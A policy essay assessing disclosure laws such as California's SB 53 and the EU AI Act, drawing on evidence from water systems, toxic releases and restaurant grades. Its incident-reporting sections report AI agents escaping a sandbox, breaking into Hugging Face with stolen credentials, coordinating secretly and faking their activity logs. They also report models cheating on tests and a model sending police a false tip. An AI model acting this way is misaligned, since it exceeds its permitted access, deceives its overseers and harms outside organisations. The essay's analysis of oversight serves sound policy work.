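Since the late 1990s, American water systems that serve a resident community have had to produce an annual customer report listing any violations of drinking-water standards. *The impacts of the "right to know"* (Bennear and Olmstead, 2008) studied 517 systems in Massachusetts from 1990 to 2003. Larger utilities, which had to mail the report to every customer, reduced their total violations by 30% to 44%. Severe health violations fell by 40% to 57%, according to the Transparency Policy Project, a research group at Harvard.

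The two economists and a colleague later repeated the test nationally in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* (Baker, Bennear and Olmstead, 2022), using data on more than 46,000 water systems from 1990 to 2001. They found that disclosure cut health-related violations by about 33% and the effect lasted at least four years. Whether a system had to mail its report, publish it in a newspaper or post it online made little consistent difference.

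Baker and colleagues think disclosure most likely worked here because gathering and reporting the data taught water systems' operators about their own problems, but they had no data on the systems' internal processes to test this. Pressure from customers seems a less likely explanation. A water system is normally a local monopoly, so unhappy customers can't switch. They can buy bottled water, but the researchers calculate that drinking accounts for only about 3% of household water use, so this would barely reduce demand. Customers might have complained to officials instead, but then the effect would probably have been stronger in some communities than in others, and it did not vary with customers' income or politics.

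If they are right, disclosure can work through a sixth route, in which the discloser learns something and no outsider has to react. This route avoids most of the steps that can easily fail in the reputational route.

The water results also have weaknesses. A federal audit found that states correctly reported only about 76% of health-related violations to the national database. That would bias the estimate if the missing reports were related to a system's size or record. Earlier research also found systems timing their samples to avoid detecting violations, which the national study could not check. Systems could also cheat by adding extra disinfectant, which kills microbes, whose effects customers notice quickly, but creates by-products that may cause cancer years later. Baker and colleagues tested for this and found no sign that systems had traded microbial violations for by-product violations.

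Self-reporting is a bigger problem with the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986 after the chemical disaster in Bhopal, India. Factories must report how many pounds of each listed chemical they release. Most of these releases are legal, so the inventory, like SB 53, makes information public without setting an acceptable level. James Hamilton's *Pollution as News* (1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the government first published the figures, in June 1989. In *Information as Regulation* (1997), Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose share prices fell most later cut their reported emissions more than others in their industry.

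Factories may estimate the emissions they report to the US Toxics Release Inventory, and a new method of estimation can lower the reported figure without any change in actual emissions. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (2006), Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared the inventory with readings from government air monitors, which did not always show the large declines that companies had reported. AI developers can also choose how they test their own models, and an easier test or a less determined tester will make a model look less dangerous.

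### The contested case of restaurant grades

In January 1998 Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a hygiene grade to display in the window. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) covers 13,544 restaurants. Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Revenue had not responded to hygiene scores before the grades, but once they were displayed, restaurants with an A earned 5% more than those with a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California.

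Restaurant hygiene grading became the standard example of disclosure that works, and *Full Disclosure* used it as the model for its action cycle. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) reports that nearly 30 jurisdictions worldwide have since adopted grades, and that officials and commentators cited the illness result in 61% of the debates it identified.

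Ho and colleagues extended the hospital data from five years to 26 and found another explanation. Southern California had suffered one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history, apparently caused mainly by one egg ranch, and it was subsiding just as Los Angeles introduced restaurant grades. The salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles in 1998, but by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants. Ho and colleagues also ran Jin and Leslie's model as if the rest of Southern California had introduced grades in 1998, and the estimated effect was just as large.

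They also found a flaw in the model. Jin and Leslie had used other digestive illnesses, which clean kitchens shouldn't affect, as a second comparison. A full version of this method, called triple differences, subtracts the change in other illnesses in Los Angeles, relative to its neighbours, from the same relative change in food-related illness. Ho and colleagues measured the changes in logarithms, where 0.01 is roughly 1%. Food-related admissions fell by 0.19 both in Los Angeles and in the rest of Southern California, while other digestive admissions rose by 0.08 and 0.09. The effect of the grades is then

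(−0.19 + 0.19) − (0.08 − 0.09) = 0.01,

or 0.02 before rounding, which is practically zero. The original model left out a term and so assumed that both kinds of illness followed a single trend outside Los Angeles. With the same data, it gives an effect of −0.28.

In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintain that hospital admissions did fall compared with central and northern California. They accept that the fall is not significant compared with the rest of Southern California, and suggest that the grades may have improved restaurants in neighbouring counties too. Ho and colleagues tested for such spillovers and found none. The outbreak is a better explanation than spillovers because salmonella began to fall years before the grades existed, and fell faster in Orange County than in Los Angeles in 1998.

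Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the effects on scores and revenue, and later evidence supports the idea that customers care about hygiene scores. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting the scores online reduced purchase intentions by 12% at low-scoring restaurants relative to others. But higher scores may partly reflect more lenient inspectors. The Transparency Policy Project cites earlier work by Ho that found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring in New York. In Los Angeles, customers may therefore have noticed the grades, and restaurants may have responded to them, without any measurable improvement in health.

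### Disclosure that backfires or goes unread

Armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo were financing themselves from mines, so Dodd-Frank also requires companies that use tin, tantalum, tungsten or gold ("conflict minerals") to investigate and report whether the minerals came from Congo or a neighbouring country. In the first year, most companies reported that they could not tell.

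Some buyers found it easier to avoid the region than to trace their supplies, which deprived ordinary miners of income. Dominic Parker, Jeremy Foltz and David Elsea estimated in *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (2016) that the probability of infant death in villages near the affected mines rose by at least 143%. The Congolese government also banned mining in the area from September 2010 to March 2011, so it is hard to say how much of the harm came from the American law. Still, the case illustrates that the easiest way to comply with a disclosure rule may differ from what lawmakers wanted. An AI developer, for example, may skip a test so that it has no results to disclose.

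In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011), the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reject mandated disclosure much more generally, calling it a "spectacular failure". They argue that it requires too much of everyone involved. Lawmakers have to choose the right information, companies have to present it well, and readers have to notice it, understand it and use it to make a better decision. People see so many disclosures, from loan terms to medical consent forms, that they sensibly ignore most of them. Lawmakers keep adding more because disclosure rules cost the state little and provoke less opposition than rules about conduct.

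Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument about readers applies only weakly to frontier AI. They mostly have in mind ordinary people making unfamiliar choices, whereas a few hundred specialists could do most of the useful reading of safety frameworks. Their explanation of why lawmakers like disclosure fits better, since California and New York both dropped safety standards from their bills and kept the transparency duties.

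### Rules that make companies write their own safety plans

SB 53 also requires large developers to write and follow their own safety plans. Legal scholars call this approach management-based regulation, and other industries have used it for decades.

In their standard account, *Management-Based Regulation* (2003), Cary Coglianese and David Lazer describe three ways to regulate companies. A government can require a particular technology, such as a filter; limit an outcome, such as the amount of pollution; or require each company to plan, leaving it to find its own hazards and choose its own remedies. They argue that planning rules make most sense when outcomes are hard to measure and companies differ too much for one technology to suit them all.

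Under a food safety system called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points, a meat plant works out where contamination could enter and sets a limit at each point, for instance a minimum cooking temperature. It decides in advance what to do if it misses a limit, then monitors the limits and records the results. An AI safety framework has much the same structure, but it deals with dangerous capabilities instead of bacteria. Egg producers responded to the salmonella outbreak with testing, vaccination and plans of this kind. Ho and colleagues think that programme probably did much to end the outbreak, so safety plans on farms may have achieved part of what researchers had credited to cards in restaurant windows.

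The best-known statistical test concerns toxic chemicals. Fourteen US states had passed laws requiring factories to study their use of such chemicals and plan how to reduce it. In Massachusetts, for example, a state-certified planner must approve the plan, but the factory keeps it on site, files only a summary and doesn't have to carry it out. Lori Bennear compared about 31,000 factories across the country in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). Factories subject to planning laws reduced their toxic releases by roughly 30% more than the others, but the effect faded after about six years.

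One plausible reason the effect faded is that a factory's first serious review finds the cheap improvements, leaving less for later reviews to find. Planning might stay useful for longer in AI because the models change so quickly. Bennear's data came from the Toxics Release Inventory, however, so the factories themselves reported the improvement.

Unlike the Massachusetts law, SB 53 allows a developer to be penalized for breaking its promises. A Massachusetts factory faces no penalty for failing to follow its plan, so it can include ambitious ideas without risk. Bennear's result therefore supports the idea that requiring companies to plan can reduce risk, but it doesn't show whether they plan as honestly when the plan can be used against them.

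### How frontier AI compares

The table sets AI under SB 53 beside the main cases in which researchers found an improvement.

| Field | What someone counts | Who probably responded or applied pressure | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | Citations and injuries | Investors | Federal inspectors |
| Workplaces | Violations and serious accidents | Workers, some business customers | OSHA inspectors |
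| Drinking water | Violations of health standards | The water systems themselves | State regulators, largely from the systems' own samples |
| Toxic releases | Pounds of each chemical | Investors | Companies report their own figures |
| Frontier AI, SB 53 | No common measure | Potentially staff, business customers, researchers and rivals | No routine inspector |

Frontier AI compares worst with other industries on whether harms happen often enough to measure. Ho and colleagues originally planned a randomised trial of restaurant grades in Seattle, but found that food-related hospital admissions varied so much that even a 20% effect would be hard to detect. AI catastrophes are far rarer than food poisoning. Mining disasters are also rare, but inspectors cite mines for poor ventilation or a build-up of coal dust before an explosion happens. The AI equivalents might be tests that a developer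 skipped or safeguards that outside testers defeated, but no American authority counts these. Such a count would be useful only if it tracked the real danger. In Los Angeles, restaurant hygiene scores rose without a clear fall in illness.

AI disclosures also lack comparable measures. Reporters could rank factories by pounds of a chemical because a pound is the same amount at every factory. Two AI developers testing for the same danger can use different questions, put different amounts of effort into drawing out the model's abilities, and set different thresholds for concern. Bommasani and colleagues note that AI still lacks a rigorous science of evaluation. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring a common set of tests.

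The audience for AI disclosures has some advantages over audiences in other industries. So few companies build frontier models that one small group of experts could read every framework and transparency report, which would be impossible for reports from 46,000 water systems. Each developer would also quickly hear about a penalty against another, so a single case might influence the whole industry, as OSHA's press releases influenced neighbouring workplaces. Business customers can change AI suppliers more easily than a household can change its water supply. Skilled AI researchers are scarce, which may give them bargaining power like that of the unions in Johnson's study, but the workers in that study were demanding protection for themselves, while AI researchers would mostly be demanding it for other people.

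The most important difference from SB 53 is the role of inspectors. In mines, workplaces, water systems and restaurants, an authority had already set safety rules, and the new disclosures showed who had broken them. These studies measure what disclosure adds to regulation, whereas SB 53 largely uses disclosure in place of regulation. The toxic-release inventory and the state planning laws are more like SB 53 because they also let companies decide how much risk to accept. Their results are the most relevant evidence and are encouraging, but they are also the least reliable because they rest on the companies' own figures. Illinois will move somewhat closer to the industries with inspectors when its audit requirement begins in 2028, and the EU already has an authority that can demand evidence and order changes.

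The learning effect that may explain the water results can occur even if nobody reads a company's disclosures or inspects the company, but only if the law makes the company examine something it would otherwise have ignored. The leading AI developers were already writing safety frameworks and testing for dangerous capabilities before SB 53, so they probably had less to learn from the new duties than a company that crosses the computing threshold for the first time.

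## Which models and incidents fall outside the rules?

Disclosure laws can improve safety only if they cover the models and events that matter, and by late 2026 there was reason to doubt that they did. Some of the most capable models use too little computing power to count as frontier models under the law, and AI agents can break into another company's systems without the break-in counting as a critical safety incident.

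### The computing threshold

SB 53's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers. Under the California Legislature's *CA SB53*, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a developer rewards a model for good results, such as code that works. The statute doesn't mention the computation a larger model uses to write training examples for a smaller one, although this is a common way to make small models more capable.

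*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues for measuring compute because developers can calculate it easily and it is hard to game, since using less compute generally produces a weaker model. The paper acknowledges that better algorithms gradually reduce the compute needed for a given level of performance. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that each year developers need only about one-sixth as much training compute as the year before to reach the same capability. At that rate, matching a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train in September 2025, when Newsom signed SB 53, would take only about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later.

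Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), disclosed on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) cites a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training. Counting those stages, as SB 53 does, therefore does not push the models over the law's threshold.

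By early March 2025, Anthropic had told Ethan Mollick, an academic who writes about AI, that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model but that future models would be much bigger, according to a note by Mollick that Simon Willison (2025) quoted on his blog.

Kaplan's statement covers most, but not all, of the 2026 models. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, says that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold. Nesov had earlier guessed that the Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train, and now thinks that several of them took less than 10²⁶. Outsiders have to guess because SB 53 doesn't require developers to publish a model's training compute. If they find no transparency report for a model, they can't tell whether the developer broke the law or was never required to publish one.

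### What a developer owes below the threshold

A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 when it trains, or starts to train, a single model above the threshold, so Anthropic is still covered if it releases smaller models. But most of the law's duties concern only frontier models, so a large frontier developer has far fewer duties for its smaller ones.

| Duty under SB 53 | Does it apply to a model below 10²⁶ operations? |
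|---|---|
| Publish and follow a safety framework | The company still needs a framework for its frontier models, but may leave smaller ones out |
| Publish a transparency report at release | No |
| Send Cal OES summaries of risk from internal use | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | No |
| Make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Mostly no, because the statute defines catastrophic risk as a risk from frontier models |
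| Make no misleading statements about compliance with the framework | Yes, if the framework covers the model |
| Protect employees who report dangers or violations | Still binds the company, but a danger that comes only from a smaller model may not qualify |

A company could thus have to publish a report on an old, large model but not on a new, smaller one that outperforms it. It may still publish one voluntarily. Anthropic released a system card for Haiku 4.5, one of its small models, in October 2025, before SB 53 applied to anyone. Under SB 53, such reports remain voluntary for models below the threshold, and the Attorney General couldn't penalise a company for no longer publishing them. If a company's framework promises such reports for every model, however, SB 53 might make that promise enforceable.

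A company that has never started training a model above the compute threshold has no obligations under SB 53, whatever its revenue. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, by late 2026 such a company could have built a model as capable as the best ones of late 2025 and still been exempt.

The rules also don't cover people who adapt models that anyone can download. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, find this case more worrying than the summer's escapes from AI companies. No one would have a duty to report such a worm, because it can be made without a frontier developer.

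Earlier versions of SB 53 would have narrowed the gap. According to the California Assembly's September 2025 analysis, late amendments removed models below the compute threshold from the bill. They also removed the Attorney General's power to change by regulation which developers the law covers, leaving in its place yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology. The first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, and would take effect only if the legislature passed another law.

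### The European threshold

A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations is below California's threshold but has five times the EU's. The EU also counts more of the computation involved. Recital 111 of the AI Act includes the computation used to generate synthetic training data, so a developer can't stay under the limit by having a bigger model generate that data.

The EU's threshold is also less final. Crossing 10²⁵ creates only a presumption of systemic risk, which a provider may try to rebut. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, based on factors such as its capabilities and number of users, and can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. Providers have to record training compute in the technical documentation they keep for the AI Office, so officials can find out whether a model exceeds the threshold. Providers of general-purpose models below it still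 have the basic duties of Article 53, which don't include assessing severe risks.

A lower compute threshold mainly delays the point at which capable models fall outside the rules. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a threshold ten times lower adds about 15 months. Capabilities that took 10²⁶ operations when Newsom signed SB 53 would need less than the European threshold of 10²⁵ by around the beginning of 2027. The Commission's power to designate individual models will then matter more than the threshold.

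### Models that stay inside the company

The public may also learn nothing about a model above the threshold if its developer doesn't release it. SB 53 requires a transparency report only at release, and giving outside evaluators access to the model doesn't count as a release. Until then, the public sees only what the developer's safety framework says about internal use in general.

Cal OES learns somewhat more from the confidential summaries that large developers normally send every three months. But developers have to summarise only "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. Unless its own framework commits it to making an assessment, a developer can skip it and have nothing to send. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, warn that a reporting duty without minimum requirements for the assessment rewards companies for skipping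 the assessment or doing it less rigorously.

They expect companies to use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards than the public versions, because measuring a model's full abilities requires turning off its restrictions. The gap between internal and public models may also grow as companies use AI to speed up their own research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* concedes that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs" today. The company has begun to publish figures that SB 53 does not require, on how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) and how it divides its computing power.

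European law has a similar gap because its duties mostly start when a provider puts a model on the market. Recital 97 excludes a model that a company uses purely for internal processes, as long as those processes aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A signatory of the Code has to assess a model before putting it on the market, but can use it internally for months before the AI Office receives a Model Report.

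### Four kinds of critical safety incident

For reporting purposes, it shouldn't matter much whether a frontier model is public, because the duty to report a critical safety incident covers both. What matters is the definition, which is identical in California, New York and Illinois, according to Arnold and Llerena. A developer must report when:

1. someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury;
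2. a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
3. the developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
4. a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The first three categories require actual harm. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of the world's most capable model, the developer would not have to tell California unless someone was hurt as a result. The second category is narrower still, because a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. If a murderer used a frontier model's advice to poison one person, none of the four categories would clearly apply.

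Arnold and Llerena object that a government would learn of mass casualties even without a reporting law. A report is most useful when it arrives before the harm or describes something outsiders couldn't have seen. Only the fourth category covers such events, and it had its first serious test within seven months of SB 53 taking effect.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally stop them from launching cyberattacks and confined them to a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct route to the internet. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and at least one more capable model that OpenAI had not released.

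The agents found a previously unknown software flaw and used it to reach the internet. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that, according to OpenAI, they then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might be storing the test answers, and broke into its systems with the help of stolen credentials. OpenAI had told them to hack, but it had not told them to leave the sandbox or attack a real company.

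Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. On July 16 it announced that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, taking more than 17,000 actions within hours. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that the attack came from its own agents. A day earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped a sandbox and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

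In August, OpenAI staff revealed at a security conference in Las Vegas that the agents had cooperated through message boards (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). Late that month, the research groups METR and Redwood Research published the results of an outside investigation whose scope OpenAI had restricted. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, they found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. OpenAI had noticed irregular activity as early as May.

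The public learned of the attack because the victim noticed and disclosed it, and OpenAI then chose to explain. If the agents had broken into a company with weaker monitoring, OpenAI might have been the only one that knew. KQED points out that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how often something similar has happened at a company that kept quiet.

OpenAI told law enforcement about the attack, but SB 53 apparently didn't require it to report the attack to California. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told an Assembly hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold". At the same hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was well known that when the law passed, none of the frontier companies met its reporting thresholds. The Attorney General has since opened an investigation.

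### Did it meet the fourth definition?

Cal OES's conclusion is less obvious than it sounds. Arnold and Llerena analyzed the fourth category in detail in July, and some of the facts they lacked have since become public.

The agents must first have used deceptive techniques against OpenAI to subvert its controls or monitoring. In July it was doubtful that they had. Stealing the answers to OpenAI's own test looks deceptive, but the agents might have been using every available means to solve the task, and nothing public showed that they had tried to hide the theft. The faked logs change that, because a developer relies on activity logs to see what its agents are doing, and few ways of subverting monitoring are plainer than falsifying them.

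Next, the deception must have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning deception of the developer. KQED and Mission Local both describe this exception too broadly, as if SB 53 excluded whatever happens during a safety test. OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack in a controlled setting. Arnold and Llerena found no sign that it had planned for an attack on a real company, let alone for its agents to tamper with their own records, so the exception probably doesn't apply.

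Finally, the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest requirement to meet. The attack injured no one and did limited financial damage, far from 50 casualties or $1 billion. They add that almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the damage it could do, so greater hacking skill alone can't be enough.

The attack arguably does meet the test. The statute's definition of catastrophic risk lists ways a catastrophe might come about, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control, and the agents did both. SB 53 doesn't specify what "demonstrates" means. The attack fails the test if the event itself must have come close to a catastrophe, but it probably passes if the event only has to reveal a danger greater than people had thought, especially since hundreds of agents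 coordinated the attack and concealed part of what they did. Snow also gave his view before METR and Redwood published their findings about the logs.

The uncertainty makes developers less likely to report, because they are the first to interpret the definition. A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to decide whether its own model was deceptive and whether catastrophic risk has materially increased. Arnold and Llerena note that this is circular, because a company often can't answer those questions without the investigation that a report is meant to start.

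Cal OES might not have learned much even from a report. By their account, the state laws require little more than the date and a brief summary. Officials would still have had to ask how strong the sandbox was, what instructions and incentives the agents had, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether there had been earlier warnings.

### The case for a narrow definition

A spokesperson for Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 isn't meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. That is reasonable, since the theft of passwords from a payroll department, for example, reveals nothing about frontier models. Minor misbehaviour by models is also too common to report case by case. METR found earlier in 2026 that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. One model that was supposed to update a web app took a screenshot of a fake version instead. An office that received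 a report of every such event would have trouble finding the serious ones.

But this argument supports a definition that separates serious events from trivial ones, and the current definition does that badly. An attack by a developer's own agents on an outside company is easy to distinguish from payroll theft or a fake screenshot, and a rule could name it directly. California's vetoed SB 1047 came closer to doing so. It covered incidents in which a model autonomously did something no user had requested, if the behavior demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, and it did not require deception or injury. Senator Wiener believes it would have applied to the Hugging Face attack. It might have, though the increase in risk would have been open to the same dispute.

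### Later disclosures

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic and Meta revealed several cases in which their systems had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. In early September, Reuters linked OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident from May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. According to Mission Local, SB 53 didn't cover any of these incidents either.

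Anthropic reported more incidents on October 9. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* describes unintended actions that Claude took on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

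In one of the cases, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, where it ended up as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The tip fits none of the four categories, since it hurt no one and had little to do with catastrophe. Haiku 4.5 is one of Anthropic's small models and may also be below the computing threshold, in which case even a serious incident would not have been reportable.

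The delay suggests another limit on incident reporting. Developers can report only what they have noticed, and a reporting duty that starts on the day of discovery puts no pressure on them to look for incidents. Anthropic took two months to notice this. Matias and Zhang say that other companies found incidents like OpenAI's only when they went looking after OpenAI's became public.

### What Europe counts as serious

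The AI Act's definition of a serious incident also depends on actual harm, but one death is enough, and damage to property, the environment or fundamental rights can count. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and a model copying its own weights out of the company. A signatory has to report an incident if it has established, or suspects with reasonable likelihood, that its model played a role.

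The table applies the two definitions to real and hypothetical events. Except for Cal OES's view of the Hugging Face attack, the answers are interpretations of the texts, which no court has yet tested.

| Event | Reportable in California? | Reportable under the EU Code? |
|---|---|---|
| Spies steal model weights and no one is hurt | No | Yes, within 5 days |
| A user poisons one person with a model's help | Probably not | Yes, within 10 days |
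| Agents break into Hugging Face | No, according to Cal OES | Probably, within 5 days |
| A model escapes its sandbox and posts to GitHub | Probably not | Probably not |
| A model sends the police a false tip | No | Probably not |

OpenAI had no clear duty to report the Hugging Face attack in its home state. It did notify the EU authorities, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from September 2026. But GovAI adds that the European rules don't require an independent investigation of an incident or require the developer to routinely share the lessons with others. The rules also don't cover most near misses, such as the escape that ended on GitHub.

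### How to widen the rules, and at what cost

Arnold and Llerena would base reporting on how much the government or the public could learn from an event. A developer would report something unexpected, a sign of advanced ability in a dangerous field such as biology or hacking, or a failure of its safety or security measures. Either loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but a report wouldn't have to involve them. GovAI recommends including near misses and anything a model does during training, evaluation or internal use. The recommendations that the Governor of California released in November 2026 also proposed expanding incident reporting.

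Wider reporting triggers produce more reports for someone to sort. *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie study led by Scott Singer, lists this sorting among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. Arnold and Llerena would keep most reports short and require the more demanding ones only for the severe categories in today's laws.

Reporting rules also put companies that watch their agents closely at a disadvantage, because they will have more embarrassing events to report than companies that don't. GovAI suggests testing safe harbours, which would protect companies that report early and candidly, while Arnold and Llerena would let companies anonymise and aggregate some reports. Both would make reporting less damaging to companies, but a safe harbour could shelter a negligent company, and anonymous reports could hide that the same developer keeps making the same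 mistake.

In August OpenAI, which had lobbied against SB 53 the year before, went further and asked California to require developers to monitor their models during training and testing for events such as break-ins. This would deal with incidents that nobody notices, but it is much more expensive than filling in a form. OpenAI said that its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Darren Kimura, the head of a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such a rule could act as a "moat" around established companies, because smaller rivals would struggle to pay for the staff and technology. He also thinks that the protections may be necessary. Limiting the duty to large frontier developers would remove much of the objection, but would leave small developers' agents unmonitored.

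Periodic reports would suit models that a company uses internally, which have no release date to trigger a report. METR has argued that periodic reports also save time and remove the incentive to rush an assessment just before a release. California already has such a schedule, so the main change would be to specify what an assessment must contain. But quarterly reports are too slow for an emergency. Hugging Face needed to know whose agents were attacking it while it was fending them off, and OpenAI didn't connect the attack to its own agents until days later. For urgent cases, Arnold and Llerena suggest that the developer send a brief notice immediately and a full report after dealing with the problem.

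They also want an agency to have the power to refine the rules as the technology changes. The agency could remove a type of event from the list once everyone understood it, and add types that nobody had foreseen. With a broad enough mandate, it could also update the computing threshold. A yearly recommendation to the legislature is too slow for that if efficiency improves sixfold in the meantime.

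It would still have to decide what to measure. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set themselves common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect later reinforcement learning, so a legal threshold based on it would miss whatever a model learned at that stage. Tests of what the finished model can do would measure the danger more closely. Unlike compute, though, test results can't be known before training, and a developer could influence them by testing less thoroughly.

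Flexible rules also have drawbacks. Developers would find it harder to plan, and the agency would need experts who can earn far more at the companies it regulates. The agency could also use its power over the definition of an incident to narrow it, and a company may find it easier to press for a narrower definition in a technical consultation than in a public vote.

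## Is what developers publish clear enough to hold them to?

Even when SB 53 covers a model, the developer can publish every required document without making clear what it has promised. Neither reputational nor legal pressure works in that case, because critics can't point to a broken promise and the Attorney General can't sue over one. Researchers have tested for this problem by scoring how specific the frameworks are and by checking whether readers can follow a developer's revisions.

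### How specific the frameworks are

The most detailed scoring comes from SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve companies' frameworks from 0% to 100% on each of 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives "we will" more credit than "we may consider". Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%.

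The scores are low partly because the companies are being measured against the nuclear industry, which has had decades to develop its practices. But the companies also fall well short of each other's best work. A framework that combined the highest-scoring passage from any company on each criterion would score a little over 50%.

None of the twelve companies scored as high as 25% for defining how much risk it would accept. Frameworks typically use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving readers a way to tell which risks qualify. Ten of the companies scored at least 50% for explaining how they decide whether to go ahead with a model, but executives usually have the final say. OpenAI's framework, for example, leaves all final decisions to its leadership, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards, so it would be hard for OpenAI to break that rule. Several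 frameworks also measure risk against what competitors already offer, so a reader has to know about other companies' models to judge whether a model has crossed a threshold.

Stelling and colleagues accept that loose wording can be useful when a framework is mainly meant to help a company learn how to manage new risks. Nobody yet knows which safeguards work best, so the company needs room to change its mind. Loose wording becomes a problem when outsiders rely on the same document to hold the company to account, as SB 53 assumes they can. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are better suited to helping companies learn than to holding them to account.

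Their scores measure what companies write, so a careful company with a brief document would score badly. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. Some of the scores are out of date, since Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have all replaced the versions the team assessed.

More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on evidence up to June 3. The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. But it finds that these frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. xAI's framework had no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about releasing the model.

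### What companies leave out about their models

A framework describes what a company intends to do. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* criticises SB 53 for requiring little more than "disclosure of intentions" and for having no check on whether readers understand the disclosures. The first criticism is a little unfair, because transparency reports must also summarise the results of risk assessments, though these summaries often omit what a reader would need to judge the results.

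The Foundation Model Transparency Index, the broadest survey of what companies disclose about their models, has scored developers on 100 indicators since 2023. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies tended to publish the results of tests for capabilities and risks. They were much less open about how they ran the tests, whether others could reproduce them, and whether the test questions had appeared in the training data, which would inflate a model's test scores.

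Companies changed less than the fall in scores suggests. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the researchers made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. Many of the indicators, such as those on environmental impact, have little to do with catastrophic risk.

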